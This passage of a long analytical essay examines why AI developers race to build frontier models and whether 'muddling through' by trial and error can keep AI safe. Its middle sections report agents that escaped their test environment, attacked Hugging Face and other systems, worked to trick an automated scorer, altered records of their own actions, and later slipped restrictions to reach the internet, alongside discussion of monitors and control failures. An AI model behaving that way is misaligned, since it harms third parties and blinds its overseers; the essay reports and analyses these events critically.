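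By September 2017 the founders were using the argument against one another. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they feared it too. They wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their own decisions. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm. Its lawyer told the jury that OpenAI had needed it to buy computing power and keep up with DeepMind, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*.

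Then OpenAI became the company to fear. Amodei and a group of colleagues left at the end of 2020 because, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, they did not feel its leaders were taking the dangers seriously. He denies that they objected to selling AI, since he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. Business Today (2026) reported that he was blunter with Bloomberg in June 2026, asking why anyone would argue with people whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and announced that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*. He had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause less than four months earlier. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

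Whether this history counts as a failure depends on what OpenAI's founders feared. If they feared that one person or company would control AI, more competitors were the remedy, and they got them. Zuckerberg still holds this view, and said in January 2025 that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it" (Pillay, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). If the founders feared carelessness, more competitors probably made things worse, as extra teams usually do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They feared both, and don't seem to have noticed that the two fears called for opposite remedies.

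### Would somebody else have built it as soon?

Musk has stated the first step of the argument plainly. In June 2025, in remarks quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. Then he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said a person could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". He did not take the second step of claiming that his participation would make anyone safer, so his remarks explain his own wish to take part but give other people no reason to support it.

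Developers' own accounts also make it doubtful that AI, which they say was coming anyway, would have come as fast without them. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes how a "single digit number of people" drove the field forward by realising that larger networks trained on more data keep improving. He was one of them. Altman remembers that most of his colleagues did not want to release ChatGPT in November 2022 with the model they had, and that he finally said, "Let's do it."

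The first version of Claude is evidence for both sides. Anthropic had it before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei says the company held it back for roughly six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI then started the race anyway, as the argument predicts. But holding Claude back to avoid a race made sense only if one company's release could change the pace of the whole field.

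The argument is stronger now than it was in 2015, partly because so many people have acted on it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that, until DeepSeek caught up, between three and five companies could build frontier models, all of them American. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in three years, and many organisations could afford one. A single company therefore cannot keep an ability out of the world for long by declining to build it.

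A company may still affect when models reach critical levels of ability, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei himself argues that an extra year or two before then could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. If one developer's absence would add even a few months, that developer should weigh them against whatever good it does by taking part.

### More careful than whom?

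The case for the second step, that the builder's choices change the risk, is fairly good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether criminals can use a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how its developers train it, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back. FAR.AI found hundredfold differences in the cost of breaking models' safeguards, which supports his claim about misuse. His claim about loss of control has less evidence behind it, and the *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same D+ for existential safety.

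Amodei can point to sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. It paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and it published the results for its rivals to use. He also admits to difficulty. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that the company was struggling to reconcile its mission with commercial pressure. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" could build safe AI. His argument requires only that Anthropic be more careful than the likely alternative.

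There is sworn testimony that a rival developer has been careless. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, but she would have risked a perjury charge by lying.

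But founders have been bad at predicting how cautious their own companies would be. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he thought Google was too relaxed about extinction, and within five years some of OpenAI's senior researchers had left because they thought it was too relaxed as well. Musk's next attempt, xAI, came seventh of nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*. Fortune reported that it also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, through which six of its competitors share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Anthropic has the best record of the companies founded to be more careful, but it has now dropped its pledge to pause. Each founder may honestly expect to be more careful, but the new company will face the same pressure from investors and rivals as the one it was meant to improve on.

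### Does a careful leader make rivals careful?

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". He wants Anthropic to make good practice a commercial advantage, so that its rivals copy it out of self-interest. He does not mean a race to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many researchers join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. When they adopt it, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find another. He told Fridman that he regards this as success, since it doesn't matter who wins if everyone copies everyone else's good practices.

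The mechanism is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and losing them soon hurts a company. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The mechanism should also work better for kinds of caution that job candidates can see, such as publishing safety research. They can't easily tell whether a company would delay a launch by three months, and a rival that copied the delay would lose sales.

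The best-known case of copying is the safety framework. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed Anthropic's framework with their own within a few months. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that large laboratories facing similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents anyway. He adds that rivals have less reason to imitate Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue. Anthropic was supposed to raise the other companies' standards, but it may also have copied them, since it made its promises conditional after they did.

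Amodei concedes the largest difficulty, which is that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy on balance, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. But he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. A company might therefore deliberately stay a step behind, with somewhat less influence over rivals and less responsibility for hurrying them. Whether this would be better depends on how much influence it would lose, which Amodei does not estimate.

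Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the company's founding case. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complained that this case did not account for how other labs would respond, or for the enormous incentives to accelerate that Anthropic's own founders, funders and staff would face. The hiring story is at least a partial answer to the first complaint, but the second still needs an answer.

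### Influence and defence

OpenAI's reason for staying at the frontier has more to do with gaining influence than with setting an example. Pachocki recalls that in about 2017 the company sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". A frontier developer does have influence over its own models and access to governments, but others can have influence without building a rival model. Anthropic, for example, is now giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. These evaluators are in a weak position because they depend on an invitation, but a law could require developers to give them access.

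Pachocki's "strongest argument" for training much smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that for a short time defenders can use the best models to secure critical systems before attackers catch up. He expects worse threats to follow, including engineered pathogens and agents that pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. OpenAI wants aligned AI that can stop such agents in real time and invent new protections. Pachocki adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes.

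An AI defender is useful only if it is aligned, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked another company's systems. Timing is a second difficulty. A hospital has to repair its flaws between the day defenders get an ability and the day attackers get it. Suppose attackers are six months behind OpenAI, and hospitals need four months to repair the flaws its model finds. The hospitals finish with two months to spare. If the whole field moves twice as fast, attackers are only three months behind, but hospitals still need four months, so the attackers arrive a month before the hospitals are ready. The argument is therefore a good reason to give defenders early access to each new model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. It supports building the next model faster only if that widens the leader's lead over attackers.

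### The argument from China

Amodei gives China, or "authoritarian states", as his first reason why developers should not simply stop. He told an audience in early 2025 that almost every decision he makes "is balanced on the edge of a knife", Pillay reported. If developers build too fast, humanity may lose control, and if they build too slowly, "the authoritarian countries could win".

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is not the reason people gave when OpenAI began, and Altman's founding email supports them, since the rival he named was Google. But a reason can be sound even if it comes late, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 strengthened this one. They also argue that anyone who truly feared both a Chinese victory and a race would at least raise the idea of a treaty. That criticism was fair in 2025, but it is less fair to Amodei now, because his September 2026 plan ends with an attempt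 to coordinate with China on safety. In November he also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents.

Even so, fear of China is only a reason for some developer in a democracy to lead, and that developer need not be Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be there to stay ahead of China. To justify racing OpenAI, Anthropic needs the separate claim that it is safer.

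Amodei also wants to keep America's lead by denying China advanced chips, and the better that works, the more time American developers have to be careful. Speed could even backfire. Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's board, thinks the labs should pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, China could steal a superintelligence while the Americans were still building it. The labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

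China's aims are harder to establish. DeepSeek is openly trying to build AGI. It also gives away the weights of its main models, as Alibaba does with many of its own. That would be an odd way to pursue a decisive monopoly, although it lets anyone strip out the safeguards. All three Chinese companies in the *AI Safety Index* got an F for existential safety, but so did Meta and xAI, and two of the three scored higher than xAI overall. On that record, an American developer could reasonably expect a Chinese company in the lead to be less careful than Anthropic, but not necessarily less careful than xAI.

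Amodei's fear doesn't depend on China racing to superintelligence. A government that acquired powerful AI by following a few months behind could still use it to make its own rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues think China is not racing, and its cooperative official statements fit that view. In signing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, China joined the United States and Britain in warning of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leader to share or slow down.

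### "Someone else would do it"

Even if the technology would arrive just as soon without a given company, that may not excuse the company for building it. A burglar has still robbed a house even if he can prove that a second burglar was on his way there. Similarly, if five developers together cause a disaster, each may be able to say truthfully that the other four would have caused it anyway, but the five are still responsible for it together. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if that act alone harms nobody.

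Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an engineer reasoning the same way about a job at OpenAI: if the engineer turns it down, OpenAI will probably destroy the world anyway, and if OpenAI closes, Google will do it. The job also pays extremely well, but they suspect that the pay explains less of people's behaviour than cynics think.

Anthropic would reply that it is not like the burglar, because it expects to improve the outcome rather than leave it unchanged. Bernard Williams described a closer parallel in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. Anyone who judges actions only by their results will tell George to accept. Williams objected that they would be treating George's deepest convictions as one more factor to weigh and overlooking the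 fact that *he* would be the one developing the weapons.

People who care mainly about results will find Williams's worry a little too fastidious when so many lives are at stake. Anthropic's case is easier than George's in one way, since AI can also cure diseases, but harder in another. George takes a post that already exists, and nothing suggests that his arrival makes other laboratories work faster. Anthropic created a new competitor, and Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the field. His defence therefore depends on whether Anthropic's care and example reduce the risk by more than its speed adds. If they don't, Anthropic has only the burglar's excuse that someone else would have done it anyway.

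### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This follows from his argument, because if nobody could build AI safely, a careful developer would be no better than a careless one and would have no reason to lead.

But the condition is extremely hard to meet, because the difference between careful and careless builders would disappear only if failure were nearly certain. A developer that put its own chance of disaster at 80% and its rivals' at 90% would believe that safe AI was possible, and by this argument it should still lead.

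Amodei doesn't describe any evidence that would change his mind, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could. When a safety technique fails, researchers learn only that this technique doesn't work, and when a model misbehaves, its makers can blame the training. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet, and he concluded that developers should slow down. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for a pessimistic scenario in which alignment proves impossible, and it hoped that later evidence would show whether that scenario was true. Three years later, Hubinger admitted that the company still has no plan for superintelligence. That is bad news, but a person can hear it and still believe that a plan exists somewhere.

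A promise that outsiders could check would put the burden of proof on the developer. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop training stronger models if, by the time its models reached a certain level of ability, its outside evaluators could not show that a model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is watching. Uncertainty would then be a reason to stop rather than, as it is now, a reason to keep trying. Anthropic already accepts a similar burden for its most capable models, except when it is in a close race with a careless rival.

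## Why do developers expect to muddle through?

Amodei would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but neither he nor any other lab leader has a complete plan for doing so. They expect to work one out as they go. A company builds a somewhat stronger model, finds and fixes what goes wrong, then builds the next one. This method has had a serious academic defence since 1959, though the name "muddling through" makes it sound like incompetence.

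### Lindblom's two methods

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The next step would be to list every possible policy, from strict central control to no controls, and compare them all using economic theory. Lindblom called this the root method because it starts from fundamentals each time.

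Alternatively, the administrator could try to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. The administrator would then use the results to choose the next small change. This is the branch method, or muddling through. Lindblom argued that the root method can be used only for very simple problems, because nobody can systematically compare so many values in complex ones.

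Lindblom thought small steps protect people from lasting mistakes because earlier steps give some idea of what a similar one will do, nobody has to predict the effects of a great leap, and a small error can usually be reversed quickly. He also relied on other people to notice what the administrator had missed. *Assessing incrementalism* explains that he believed every important interest has a watchdog, and that policymakers make and remake policy endlessly as these groups adjust to one another. The economist John Kay recommends the same step-by-step method for business strategy.

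The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through suits only a fairly stable world, where present policies work tolerably well and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same from one step to the next. Frontier AI is not stable in this way, because the problem changes with every model.

### The same method in AI

OpenAI's version of muddling through is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each before the next. In a February 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans, Altman argued that this would let society and AI evolve together while mistakes would still do fairly little harm. He contrasted it with a company developing a very powerful system in private and then surprising the world with it. The release of ChatGPT partly supports his argument, since schools and governments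 began to deal with language models while the models were still weak.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and at Anthropic, thinks developers can improve safeguards model by model. On this view, they only need a method that works on the next model, which may help them find one for the model after that. They don't need a method today that will work for superintelligence.

Pichai believes humanity will unite if the danger becomes plain, which extends muddling through to the whole world. His hope resembles Lindblom's faith in watchdogs, but it depends on people seeing the danger while they can still do something about it. It could also keep people from uniting, if developers carry on because they expect everyone to rally later and everyone else takes the developers' calm as a sign that there is no need.

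### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, set out a fuller version in 2023 under the name "success without dignity". The name answers Yudkowsky, who had suggested that humanity was so unlikely to survive AI that it should at least try to die with dignity. Karnofsky assumed that the field of AI safety would hardly grow and would make no surprising discoveries, and he still saw a way for things to go well:

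1. Developers build AI systems about as capable as people and manage to align them. At that level the problem may turn out to be easy, or basic measures may be enough, such as having AIs look for faults in one another's work, attacking a model to expose its failures, and training it on its own internal states.
2. Developers run these systems in very large numbers, so that aligned AIs far outnumber misaligned ones.
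3. The aligned AIs do safety research, look for evidence of danger and strengthen computer security. They don't have to keep up with progress in AI for long, because a single big success might be enough. It could be a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to impose standards and monitoring, or security good enough to contain very capable AI.
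4. Misaligned AI becomes rare, and people and aligned AIs use their advantage to keep it rare.

Karnofsky expected all this to look messy up close, as he thinks most successful human projects do, including the eradication of smallpox. Flawed precautions may still help, just as a mosquito net full of holes may, and their flaws won't necessarily lead to disaster.

This argument is a persuasive answer to people who are certain of doom. But Karnofsky defends only a "nontrivial" chance of success, by which he means above 10%, and he warns his readers not to relax. Someone who gave muddling through only a 10% chance of working would be reckless to rely on it, so a developer that relies on it needs to argue for a much higher estimate.

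Karnofsky's case also depended partly on the models of early 2023. The best ones had gone through a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning, so they had few chances to learn that cheating gets rewarded. He guessed that the situation would get worse. Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of training, and in 2026 it contributed to the most serious failure any developer has reported.

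### What trial and error needs

Lindblom's administrator can recover from being wrong about inflation because shoppers notice when prices rise, the country survives a bad year, the government can change its policy, and the figures arrive before the next budget. Trial and error works in conditions like these, when people can see their errors, survive them, correct them, and learn from them before the next step.

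A simple calculation shows what happens when developers learn too slowly. Suppose the next model has a 5% chance of causing an error nobody can recover from. If the risk stays at 5% for each of ten models, the chance of getting through them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If developers learn enough to halve the risk with each model, the chance rises to about 90%. If the models become dangerous faster than developers learn, and the risk grows by a fifth each time, the chance falls to about 24%.

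A developer partway through could not easily tell whether the risk was staying level, halving or growing. The chance of getting through the first three models is about 86% if the risk stays level, 91% if it halves and 83% if it grows, so a clean record after three models would be almost no evidence that the method was working. Developers have to look at smaller failures instead, such as a relatively large one at OpenAI in July 2026.

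### The attack on Hugging Face

During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and attacked outside companies, chiefly Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI's request. The investigators found that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

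The dates below come from Forlini's article, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of this |
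| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and attacked outside companies | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
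| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |

OpenAI's staff saw the errors but took about eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what was going on, and Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew who was behind it. According to Yang Chen (杨宸) in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI Continues to Pause Frontier Model Training"), Pachocki admitted that the company already had tools to detect what a model was trying to do but had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the model. Companies of every kind fail in this way, and better procedures usually help.

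Other parts of the incident are harder to compare with ordinary mistakes. METR and Redwood found that the agents had put a great deal of effort into altering the records of their own actions. An economist who misreads inflation figures doesn't face this problem, because inflation can't alter the figures. Axios also reports that some agents had received rewards during training after using methods that OpenAI never intended. A developer that overlooks a mistake in training may teach the model to repeat it, rather than just leaving it uncorrected as an administrator would.

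The incident was survivable. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, but OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including attacks on American and Australian government websites and some in which agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to get a better test score. Agents with a more harmful aim could have done much more damage with the same access.

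The case also exposes a gap in iterative deployment. Altman expected society to learn from each model as OpenAI released it, but this model had not been released. A developer's most dangerous mistakes may now happen before deployment, when society has had no chance to learn from the model.

### What OpenAI corrected

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed the work to resume piece by piece. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of this slowdown. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Fortune (2026) reported that experts put the cost of the investigation's computing power at $4 million to $15 million.

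OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires automatic monitoring of all training and testing in which a strong model uses tools. Previously, it monitored only the work it considered riskiest. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it looks like a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also set clearer rules about who can stop a run, and it now rewards models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely.

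These corrections address real causes. The agents had spent most of their effort on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In later experiments, the same kind of model was more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had tuned those monitors while reviewing the incident, to catch behaviour it already knew about, so this result may overstate how well they would detect the next failure, which may look different.

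Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. In August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over the risk of hacking. OpenAI therefore applied the lesson of the attack to its next model, which is how muddling through is supposed to work.

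On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new protections, another agent in training got past the company's restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It stopped all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

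An optimist can fairly point out that the alarm came in minutes instead of weeks, that the agent apparently did little harm, and that OpenAI responded to a small breach with a broad pause. But this was the second time OpenAI had failed to keep a model off the internet, and it had just spent two months on the problem while the whole industry watched. It also may not have found everything. Kahn reported that Transluce, an independent research firm, had seen evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI is not uniquely careless, since Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

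Hugging Face, Transluce, METR and Redwood all acted much like the watchdogs Lindblom described, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. But Lindblom's watchdogs can see a government's policy for themselves, whereas METR and Redwood examined only the week from 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked them to study that period.

### Less time between steps

Whether developers can learn before the next step depends on how fast the steps come. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure this pace. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

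According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

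Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic each got one boost from the same technique, and Anthropic got it later, in which case one speedup is no reason to expect another. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress on a similar index roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

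The sevenfold acceleration in the decline of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for METR, may also be partly due to delayed gains. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous writer argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then got two years of gains at once. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, two years of progress would lower the loss by 0.044. The new rate of 0.156 a year achieves that in less than four months, so delayed gains can explain a longer decline only if OpenAI had missed more progress than the old rate implies. That is possible, since the old rate comes from the years when pretraining was going badly. If gw is right, the decline should soon slow down.

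Even a temporary doubling in the speed of development makes muddling through harder. Suppose a developer builds a new generation of models every eight months and needs two months to discover and understand a serious failure, roughly as long as OpenAI took in 2026. That leaves six months to fix the problem. If a generation takes only four months, two are left, a third as long. The developer could keep to eight months, but each new model would then be a larger step away from anything it had tested. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's August pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than adopt a fixed delay.

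Developers have to measure a step to know how large it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, but it does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI traced part of the July misbehaviour to reinforcement learning, so a developer that judged its steps by loss alone could miss such a change.

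In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have passed the threshold without recognising it. Either way, a threshold gives little warning if people are still arguing months later about whether a model has crossed it.

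### The steam engine

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible, with building a steam engine in between. Hubinger has said that the problem is at the easy end if developers only need to train away faults that are easy to detect, and he expects them to succeed in that case.

Some critics doubt that they would manage even then, because engineers learned to build good steam engines by first building bad ones. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 but gave up on fixing its problems, and others improved it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which pumps had never needed, and he reportedly drove it into a wall. The next inventor could learn from the crash, but the critics ask what would have happened if it had killed everyone who might have built a second vehicle.

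Developers of an AI able to take over the world might find that methods that worked on every earlier model fail on this one, for a reason they could have fixed with a few more months of tinkering. OpenAI had a similar but survivable failure in July. It had tested its isolated environment beforehand, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

The argument assumes a fairly sudden change from models whose failures people can survive to models whose failures they can't. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, a missing safeguard should cause survivable failures first. The July attack was arguably one of these. Developers would also have AIs nearly as capable as the new one to help check it, which is a large part of Karnofsky's hope. But the danger jumps when models acquire a new ability, such as recognising that they are being tested, and faster progress makes these jumps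 larger or more frequent.

Karnofsky considers three reasons why his hope might fail. AI might surpass its supervisors very quickly, human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might be able to do catastrophic harm even when surrounded by aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely, but any one of them could be enough for his hope to fail. If each independently had a 40% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

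### A fallback without a plan

Aschenbrenner made a different complaint in 2023, before he began to argue for an American lead. He thought the labs were proposing to improvise and hope for the best, which "should be Plan B or Plan E", not Plan A. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning overall. He wanted an effort on alignment like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccine development.

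He believed that alignment was solvable, that experiments on real models would teach researchers more than abstract theory, and that the labs' approach was the closest thing to a plausible plan. But he worried that developers might reach superhuman AI without knowing whether their methods worked, and would then have to either gamble on using it or risk holding back a system that was in fact safe. The dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a mild example of the ambiguity he feared.

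Lindblom would probably have replied that a complete plan for a problem this complex is an illusion. That is a good defence of taking small steps, but it doesn't excuse spending little on learning from them. Improvisation is also supposed to be a fallback for when a main plan fails, and three years after Aschenbrenner's complaint there is still no main plan. OpenAI has no theory of how training carries over to new situations, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence.

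### Can society still change its mind?

Even a harm that people notice in good time may be hard to undo. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

AI is already becoming hard to stop or withdraw. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and that a record one third of American wealth was in those same shares. A government that wanted to stop the technology for a year would have to accept losses on that scale. OpenAI could withdraw its research model because it ran on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. OpenAI expects open models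 to match the abilities of the July agents soon.

Collingridge recommended choices that remain easy to reverse, rather than waiting for certainty that would never come. This adds reversibility as a condition to Lindblom's advice, and it counts against the way AI is now built, because companies commit to computing power years ahead and compete to make customers dependent on their products.

The most reassuring reply is that AI is a "normal technology", as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and institutions to use those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Organisations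 where mistakes do the most harm, such as hospitals, courts and power companies, also tend to be the most cautious. If AI spreads like this, society will have years to see the harm and adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that avoiding disaster requires perfect alignment. Engineers already protect dangerous systems through restricted access, monitoring, audits and backups, none of which requires the machine to have good values. OpenAI's July failure fits this view rather well. The company's staff missed alarms and left a safeguard switched off, and its main remedies were better isolation and monitoring.

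But slow adoption gives little protection against what happens inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need customers such as hospitals to adopt them first. An AI that helps with AI research needs only the approval of the people who built it, and they adopt AI more eagerly than anyone else. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from METR's findings that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

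Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that METR measured progress mostly on tidy tasks with clear answers, and that research also involves slow experiments, scarce chips and judgment. They may be right. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found none that would obviously limit progress within a year. Delays like those that slowed the spread of electricity could take longer than a year to appear, but developers now build their next model in less time than that.

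## Do developers think they can personally avoid the danger?

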